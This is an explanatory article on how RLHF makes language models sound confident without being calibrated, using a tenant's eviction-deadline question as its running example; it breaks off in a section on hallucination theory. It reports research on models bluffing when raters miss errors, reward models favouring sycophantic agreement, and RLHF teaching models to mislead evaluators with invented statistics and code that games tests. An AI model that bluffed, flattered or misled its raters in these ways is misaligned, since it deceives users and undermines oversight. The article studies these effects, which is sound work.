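# Why models trained on human feedback are trusted for plausible answers but not for calibrated high-stakes decisions

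## Plausible answers, calibrated probabilities and decisions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still one part of turning a language model into a chat assistant. These assistants write fluent, orderly answers that readers tend to find convincing. Whether a reader should act on such an answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

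Suppose an assistant correctly answers nine in ten questions about legal deadlines, and two people ask it how many days a tenant in their state has to appeal an eviction judgment. It tells both of them ten days, with a short, clear explanation. One is a law student making revision cards. If the answer is wrong, she loses a mark or finds the mistake in class. The other is a tenant who plans to file on the eighth day. If the limit is actually five days, he loses the right to appeal and perhaps his home, which a call to the court clerk would have prevented. The answer is the same and equally likely to be right for both of them, but an error would harm the tenant far more, so he should still call the clerk, while the student can rely on the answer.

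### The training pipeline

Training starts with a base model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It does little except continue the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then produces web-like text about the governor of Florida, federal money for faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009.

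Instruction tuning comes next. Developers keep the next-token objective but train only on curated examples of questions with good answers, and the model learns to respond with an answer. Tülu 3 405B has been through instruction tuning and the later stages. Given the same opening words, it replies in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone no single text is the correct one to imitate. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. In one comparison reproduced in the survey, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One system answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last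 update, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more courteous and more cautious. We can't tell from the recorded preference which of these qualities led to the choice.

From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices:

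P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score would not change it. A reward score on its own therefore cannot serve as the probability that an answer is true. The formula gives only the probability that a person would pick one answer over another.

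In the last step, policy optimisation, the model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the instruction-tuned model. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty, training may exploit flaws in the scoring without improving the answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

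RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which covers all training after the base model. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program or an answer key shows to be correct and suits mathematics and code. The standard rewards in RLHF and RLVR don't compare the probabilities a model states with what turned out to be true.

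### Four properties and how to measure them

Plausibility is how convincing an answer looks to a reader who has not checked it. It depends on both the text and the reader, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how consistently a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

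In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe two hypothetical models that are both right 90% of the time. One is less confident when it is wrong, which warns the user. The other model's errors look just like its correct answers. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two models, but they are the kind of score that developers publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

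The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For calibration the commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

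ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The Brier score needs no bins. With p_i for the confidence in answer i, and y_i equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better on both. Four invented models show how the properties come apart.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
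|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states 0.70 on every answer | 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: states 0.95 on half its answers (95% of them right) and 0.45 on the rest (45% right) | 70% | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| C: gives the same answers as B, but states 0.99 and 0.91 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| D: states 0.95 on every answer | 30% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model C ranks its answers as well as B does, but its probabilities are far too high. All four models could write equally persuasive prose, even though D's would be mostly wrong.

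Model A also exposes the weakness of ECE. A model that always reports its average accuracy puts every answer into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree by construction, and the error comes out at zero. The Brier score resists this trick. Take a single question on which the model's true chance of being right is p, and let it report q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

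The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The best report for each question is therefore its true probability, and a model that always reports the overall average incurs a penalty of (q − p)² wherever the true probability differs from that average. This penalty accounts for the entire 0.0625 difference between A's and B's scores before rounding. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

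The Brier score also has a drawback, which is that a model can score well through accuracy alone. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.10. This is better than model B's score, even though the constant confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored several crude ways of assigning confidence. Always reporting 0.5, the average accuracy, gave an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, as expected from the algebra. More troublingly, a method that used only the difficulty of the question reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would pass for a good result in a real evaluation. Such a method could flag the tenant's question as hard, but it would give "five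 days" and "ten days" the same confidence.

Measuring calibration across all of a model's answers can also hide miscalibration on particular subjects. Suppose a model states 0.85 confidence on both trivia, where it is right 95% of the time, and eviction law, where it is right 75% of the time. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 85%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet a tenant asking about eviction law would get answers that are right less often than the model's stated confidence implies.

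### The decision threshold

To connect confidence with action, one has to put a price on error. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost λ, and abstention earn 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use these payoffs to test whether models abstain more as the stated penalty rises. If the probability of being right is p, acting on the answer earns on average

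p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Acting is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, that is, when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 0.5 at λ = 1, where an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and rises to 0.8 at λ = 4, 0.952 at λ = 20 and 0.990 at λ = 100. Harm and good are both measured relative to abstaining. For the tenant, abstaining means ringing the clerk, and a right answer saves him that call, so λ is the number of calls that would be as bad for him as losing the appeal. It may well be 1,000, which puts the threshold at 0.999. The student's λ is perhaps 1, so an assistant that is right nine times in ten is well above her threshold of 0.5.

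Now let λ be 20 and suppose that a model outputs a probability of 0.97 for its answer. This is above 0.952, so the rule is to act. If the probability is accurate, each such decision earns 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = +0.37 on average. But if answers given this probability are right only 85% of the time, each decision earns 0.85 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.15 on average, and a user who follows the rule correctly would have done better not to consult the model at all.

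Each percentage point of overconfidence lowers the expected result by (1 + λ)/100. At λ = 20 that is 0.21 per point, so twelve points lower the result by 2.52. At λ = 1 the same twelve points lower it by only 0.24, from the +0.94 implied by the stated probability to +0.70, and acting is still the right choice. Overconfidence that hardly matters in everyday use can therefore reverse the decision when errors are much more harmful, and people who have relied on an assistant for small things may have had no occasion to notice it.

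The table's models show that discrimination makes a gain possible, but users also need accurate probabilities to know which answers to act on. At λ = 10, the threshold for acting is 0.909. None of model A's answers are worth acting on, so its user gains and loses nothing. Model B's user acts on the better half of its answers and gains 0.45 on each of those. Both of model C's stated probabilities are above the threshold, so its user acts on every answer and loses 2.30 per decision, even though C ranks its answers as well as B does.

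A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that a model's high-confidence answers are well calibrated, because it does not show where the errors lie. A model could overstate its confidence by twelve points on the most confident sixth of its answers, be perfectly calibrated on the rest, and still have an ECE of 0.02. Those most confident answers are the ones that clear a high threshold. A sample of 100 answers stated at 0.97 is enough to detect a gap that large, since a calibrated model would make about three errors and a model with 85% accuracy would make about fifteen. Distinguishing 97% accuracy from 95% takes many more answers, because the expected error counts in a sample of 100 are three and five, and chance alone moves each by about two.

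### Which confidence the user sees

The p in the threshold has to come from somewhere, and a language model offers three candidates.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying them along an answer gives the probability of that exact string, which researchers often adjust for length because long answers would otherwise look doubtful. The result depends on the answer's wording as well as the claim it makes. A model might split its probability evenly between "ten days" and "10 days", giving each less than half, even though both make the same claim. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D.

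Stated confidence is a figure or phrase in the answer, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates it like any other text, so post-training can shape it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) notes that reward models tend to favour high confidence. The remaining signal is behaviour: a hedge ("probably", "it may be worth checking"), an expression of doubt, or a refusal to answer.

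Users such as the tenant see only the text, including any stated confidence, hedges and refusals. They do not see token probabilities, which companies often withhold even from programmers who pay for access to their leading models. Software with access to these probabilities can apply a threshold to them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a good result for one is no evidence about the other.

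Hedges are poorly suited to showing whether a probability meets a threshold. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest probability that various hedged answers conveyed, and the English ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. The range from 0.952 to certainty is less than five points, so a reader who takes "very likely" in the ordinary way cannot tell whether the answer meets the threshold. A model that refuses to answer makes the decision for the reader using its own threshold, and it may have no information about how much an error would harm that person. A threshold strict enough for the tenant would leave the student without an answer she could safely have used.

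## How human ratings come to reward confident-sounding answers

A rater might compare two replies to the tenant's question: "You have ten days to appeal" and "I think it's ten days, but check with the court clerk." Both give the same deadline, so a rater without the state's statutes at hand has little to judge by except how the replies are worded. Raters don't always pick the firmer reply, and in the comparison about South Africa's president, the rater preferred the more cautious one. But even a slight average preference for firm answers can change how a model writes, because training amplifies it.

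### How training amplifies a small preference

The Bradley–Terry formula also works backwards, from raters' choices to scores. If raters pick A over B with probability P, the scores that fit their choices differ by

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers by minimising a loss. For each comparison the loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for an answer and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Suppose that raters choose the more confident version in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, and let g be the confident version's score minus the other's. The average loss over these comparisons is −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln σ(−g), which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, at g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. A reward model that fits the data well will learn to score the confident version higher by about this amount, even if its developers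 didn't intend it to.

Policy optimisation then looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus the drift penalty, where π_ref is the instruction-tuned model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sums run over all possible answers y to a prompt. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summed to one, gives the optimum:

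π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's. The odds of answer A against answer B are therefore their old odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose the instruction-tuned model gives the confident and hedged versions equally often, and β is 0.1. The reward gap of 0.405 then multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^4.05, or about 58. The trained model gives the confident version about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the hedged version in four out of ten comparisons. The table shows the share of confident answers at the optimum for other values, again starting from an even split.

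| Raters who prefer the confident version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty it moves towards whichever version wins more often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the effect. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, and developers can rescale rewards, which changes what a given β means. The table therefore shows the direction in which training changes the model and how far it could go, but doesn't predict how often any particular assistant will hedge.

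The change in style also makes a confident tone less informative about whether an answer is right. If a model is right 70% of the time and, before RLHF, answers confidently in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, then 90% of its confident answers are right. If RLHF multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 58 in both kinds of case, without changing what the model knows, the model answers confidently in 99.6% of the cases where it is right and 94% of those where it is wrong. Only 71% of its confident answers are then right. At an error penalty of λ = 4, the decision threshold is 0.8, so a user could have acted on the confident answers before RLHF but should not afterwards.

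### When bluffing pays

That example assumes raters like confidence equally in right and wrong answers. A rater who notices an error will usually mark the answer down, so training discourages confident guessing more when raters catch more errors.

Let a confident answer earn 1 unless the rater catches it in an error, in which case it costs c. A hedged answer earns h regardless. If the answer has a chance e of being wrong and raters catch a share d of errors, confidence earns on average

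1 − e × d × (1 + c)

This is more than h, so that confidence pays, when

e < (1 − h) / (d(1 + c))

Suppose h = 0.5 and c = 1. If raters catch every error (d = 1), a confident answer earns a higher expected reward than a hedged one only when its chance of error is below 25%, so a model trained on these rewards should hedge when the chance is higher. If raters catch one error in five (d = 0.2), the limit rises to 125%. The chance of error can't exceed 100%, so the confident answer always earns more, even if it is certainly wrong. To bring the limit back to 25%, the penalty for a caught error would have to rise from 1 to 9.

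The decision threshold from the previous section is the special case where h = 0, d = 1 and c = λ. A confident answer then has the higher expected reward when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is the correct threshold for a user with that error penalty. If raters miss four errors in five, the threshold at λ = 4 falls from 80% to zero. Developers who choose the penalty carefully will still train a model that bluffs if their raters can't find the mistakes.

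Raters' ability to spot errors will vary a great deal with the subject. Most people can see that a recipe has left out the flour, but few can see that an answer about eviction law gives the wrong deadline. Tenants most need a warning on answers of the second kind.

### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran an early test of whether reward models score answers higher just for expressing confidence. They started with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They added random confidence scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, and an instruction explaining the 0-to-10 scale. They ran four comparisons on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and on Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as reward scores because it was trained with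 DPO.

| What the reward model compared | Which answer tended to score higher |
|---|---|
| The better and the worse answer, unaltered | The better one |
| The better answer with low confidence, the worse with high | The worse one won far more often than without the scores |
| The better answer with high and with low confidence | The high-confidence copy |
| The worse answer with high and with low confidence | The high-confidence copy |

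The last comparison is the most telling because both copies contain the same poor answer, so a reward model that tracked quality would favour the copy with low confidence. Leng and colleagues repeated the tests on other reward models and found the same preference for high confidence in all of them, to varying degrees. It weakened when they removed the instruction about the scale.

They also asked Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B to state their confidence before and after preference training. Llama3-8B was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and Tulu-2-7B with DPO. Before this training, the instruction-tuned models gave a range of confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Afterwards, both gave mostly scores near the top. The other five test sets showed the same shift.

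Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama3-8B it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, the ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Accuracy on the same test rose from 72% to 76%, so the model's near-maximum confidence was slightly closer to its actual accuracy. For Mistral-7B, the ECE rose on five of six tests when the models answered without reasoning first, but never by more than 0.02.

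The overconfidence also didn't begin with RLHF. When asked for immediate answers to grade-school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B got 12% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. Preference training could hardly have made this worse.

Leng and colleagues found clearer evidence when they trained another version of Llama3-8B with the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The standard PPO runs had not asked for scores, so training could not directly reward high ones. On the maths problems, the new version got 10.5% right, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.50. The accuracy and the ECE add up to 1, as they would if the model stated full confidence in every answer. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.22 and its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.17 and 0.58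 for standard PPO, so its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model learns to state high confidence when training can reward it directly. Leng and colleagues later developed corrected training methods that link the reward for stated confidence to the quality of the answer.

### What annotators prefer

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain answers with confidence scores, so few raters could have judged them. Reward models that favor "Confidence: 9" must therefore have generalized from something else they learned, perhaps that raters tend to prefer assured writing.

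In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty ("I'm sure it's"), and weakeners, which express doubt ("I'm not certain, but maybe"). The datasets included Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and OpenAI's comparisons of web-assisted answers. They expected to find more strengtheners in the answers that annotators chose.

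Strengtheners, or declarations of certainty, appeared slightly less often in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Weakeners, or hedges, also appeared less often in chosen texts (4.47%) than in rejected ones (5.02%). In direct comparisons, annotators preferred weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. So annotators disliked hedges but did not particularly like declarations of certainty. Plain statements that didn't mention their own reliability, such as "You have ten days to appeal," did best.

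These differences are small, and the counts can't establish that hedging caused the rejections. People and models often hedge because they know less, so a hedged answer may also be worse, and annotators may be rejecting it for its content. But even small differences matter once training amplifies them. Depending on what "9% less often" means, plain texts would win between 52% and 55% of comparisons with hedged ones. If a model started with an even split between plain and hedged answers, the optimum at β = 0.1 would be between 72% and 86% plain answers.

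Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They had it score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 5.89 between plain and weakened openings implies that a plain answer would be preferred 99.7% of the time, far more often than annotators actually preferred one. Part of the excess may come from scoring fragments, since the reward model had learned from full answers. But the reward model may also have turned the annotators' mild preference into a nearly absolute one before policy optimisation started.

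The models' writing fits this account. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did the reverse. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its base and chat versions. OpenAI's models may have differed in more than their training stage, so the reversal is suggestive on its own and more persuasive alongside the annotators' choices and the reward scores.

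### Newer reward models

Developers have known about these problems for several years. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias remained in five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They took questions with known answers and added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some of the replies. They reasoned that a sound reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last.

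None of the five models ranked the answers in that order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one in only 46% of cases on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 2.4% of cases.

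The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it could answer, and on 98.6% of those it got wrong, where doubt would have been appropriate. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was an exception on one dataset, PlausibleQA, where it scored the plain version higher on 85% of the questions it could answer but only 24% of those it couldn't.

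The oldest of the five reward models, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest penalty for hedging, at 9.4 points against 23 to 31 for the others. It was close to guessing on some of these tasks, so it had less accuracy to lose. The difference therefore doesn't mean that reward models have become more biased, but the better ones still have the bias.

Fein and colleagues found more reassuring results when they attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence instead of a hedge. They measured how closely each reward model's preferred label tracked whether it had picked the right answer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skywork-Llama-8B scored 0.35, the Allen Institute's model 0.27 and the OpenAssistant model zero. The better reward models thus favored high confidence somewhat more when they had picked the right answer,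 which is unexpected given the blanket preference that Leng and colleagues reported.

The hedging penalty was also fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward models' internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and subtracted it. The average penalty fell to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the reward models could evidently tell good answers from bad without the penalty. Fein and colleagues did not train any chat models with the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much more such models would hedge.

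Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such corrections redirect training pressure towards whatever else the reward model favours. For example, models tend to write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate, so a developer who penalises long answers will also penalise many hedges. *BiasReducer* (September 2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in reward models, still listed a preference for assertive language among the faults to correct.

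Some developers use a language model in place of human raters, and its judgments then depend heavily on the form of the question. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) gave a model pairs of equally correct answers that differed only in style, and it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. When the model judged the same kinds of answer one at a time, it was 99.8% accurate, with no meaningful difference between assertive and hedged answers. An early pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in these single judgments, but it largely disappeared once the researchers fixed faults in their test material. Apparently, a judge can consider two answers equally good and still almost always choose the same style when it has to pick one. RLHF collects its data through this kind of forced choice. However, the result comes from one model, and human raters are much less uniform.

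### Agreement with the user

An answer can also convince readers by matching what they already believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the tenant had written, "I'm fairly sure I have ten days. Is that right?" The reply "Yes, you have ten days" would strike him as sensible. A correction to five days would be unwelcome, and he might well mark it down if he were rating the answers.

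Preference data can teach a model to agree with users in the same way it teaches confidence. If raters favour agreeable answers slightly more often than accuracy would justify, the reward model learns that bias and policy optimisation amplifies it. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and others showing that models trained on preferences often score agreement with the user above a correct answer. They tested whether this was still true, using only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

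All five reward models still favored a wrong answer in some cases when the user suggested it, although they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. The rate ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for the old OpenAssistant model. The Allen Institute's model was much newer but nearly as bad, at 58%.

The method that had worked on hedging did not fix this bias. When Fein and colleagues subtracted a direction for agreement, the reward models also gave lower scores to answers that agreed with users who were right. Agreement is often correct, so a reward model can't simply ignore it, as it can a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". Scoring agreement properly requires judging whether the user is right, and on questions where raters and reward models can't do that, they still favor agreement.

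### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how training models on human ratings affects the people who judge the answers. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), reports that RLHF made wrong answers harder to recognise.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model, based on Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one learned from people's judgments on this task and one from general chat preferences. The other task was programming, where the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available, not on human ratings. Those tests stood in for the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study. After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes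 to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, while the share of outputs that were actually correct barely changed. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as right, also rose.

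| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the rise, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues describe arguments with invented statistics that looked authoritative, and tangled programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote.

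A year later, at the same conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, to nearly every question. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so for most questions the model never received the part that held the answer. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answer, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

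Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Originally, reward had risen while accuracy stagnated. This time accuracy rose too, by more than 20 points to around 70%.

Their replication also has limits. When they restored the cut-off stories but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, yet the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain a model for the other reading set-up or for programming, where they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which they say has already appeared in products trained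 on users' feedback.

Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended is debatable. The paper had not mentioned these features and had presented the set-up as standard practice, so readers could not judge how much the results depended on them.

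The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers from these trained models. But we can no longer infer from the size of the effect how large it would be in ordinary RLHF, where a competent developer would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. The programming result stands for now, with some doubt, because nobody has rerun the experiment with complete problem descriptions.

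The dispute also fits the bluffing formula. A reward model without the story catches hardly any errors, so d is near zero and a confident argument earns a high reward however likely it is to be wrong. With the story, the reward model can detect errors and begin to reward accuracy. Wen and colleagues found something similar in a control experiment: when they rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's errors misled evaluators far less often. In ordinary RLHF, developers can supply a missing story, but they often can't supply a rater who knows the eviction law of every state, or a reward model trained on such a rater's judgments.

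Even before RLHF, the evaluators on the reading task accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, where a coin toss would have accepted half. They had the source and were paid more for correct judgments, yet they caught only 53% to 59% of errors. At those rates, with h = 0.5 and c = 1 as before, a confident answer would be rated higher on average than a hedged one until its chance of being wrong reached 42% to 47%. If raters caught every error, that threshold would be 25%.

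## Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Human raters reward bluffing when they miss errors. Grading against an answer key catches every error, but it can still reward bluffing if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. In the bluffing formula, this is the case where d = 1, h = 0 and c = 0. A confident answer then scores higher on average than "I don't know" if it has any chance of being right.

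In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this point to explain overconfidence. *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They argue that, even without human raters, next-word training makes base models produce such errors and accuracy scores then discourage developers from training them away.

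### Errors from next-word training

Suppose a base model's training text gives Einstein's birthday thousands of times but never gives the birthday of a certain retired schoolteacher. The model still completes "Her birthday is" with a date, because such sentences usually continue with one. Nothing in the text makes one date more likely than another, so the model gives each of the 365 dates (ignoring leap years) a probability of 1/365 and is wrong 364 times in 365. Base models seldom make spelling mistakes because spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that recur throughout the text.

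Kalai and colleagues generalise the example by comparing generation with classification. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and erroneous otherwise. They prove that

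generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that next-word training keeps small. For the schoolteacher there are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the classifier labels them all erroneous. It misclassifies only the true statements, which gives an error rate of one half. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, compared with the model's actual error rate of 99.7%.

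Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen by counting those it has seen exactly once. Removing a random birthday statement from the training text would leave that person's birthday missing only if the text stated it once. The share of birthday statements that appear only once therefore estimates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may well memorise the birthdays it sees once, but a large number of them suggests that the text omits many similar facts.

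If 20% of birthday statements appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact lower bound is 20% minus 2/364, the calibration error δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 18%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every birthday in the text. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise guesses a date at random.

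Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on small models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films, and as the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also deliberately miscalibrated T5-Small, a small language model, by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training, which cut hallucination by roughly 40%. On GPT-2 models the best reduction was 8–10%, and late repetition made the results worse. The results support the direction of the theory, though these models are far smaller than a chat assistant. The paper's two listed reviewers also have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory.

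### Two senses of calibration

The δ in the bound is the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in its training text. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that produces such statements too rarely or too often can lower its training loss by rescaling their probabilities. We can call a δ near zero next-word calibration.

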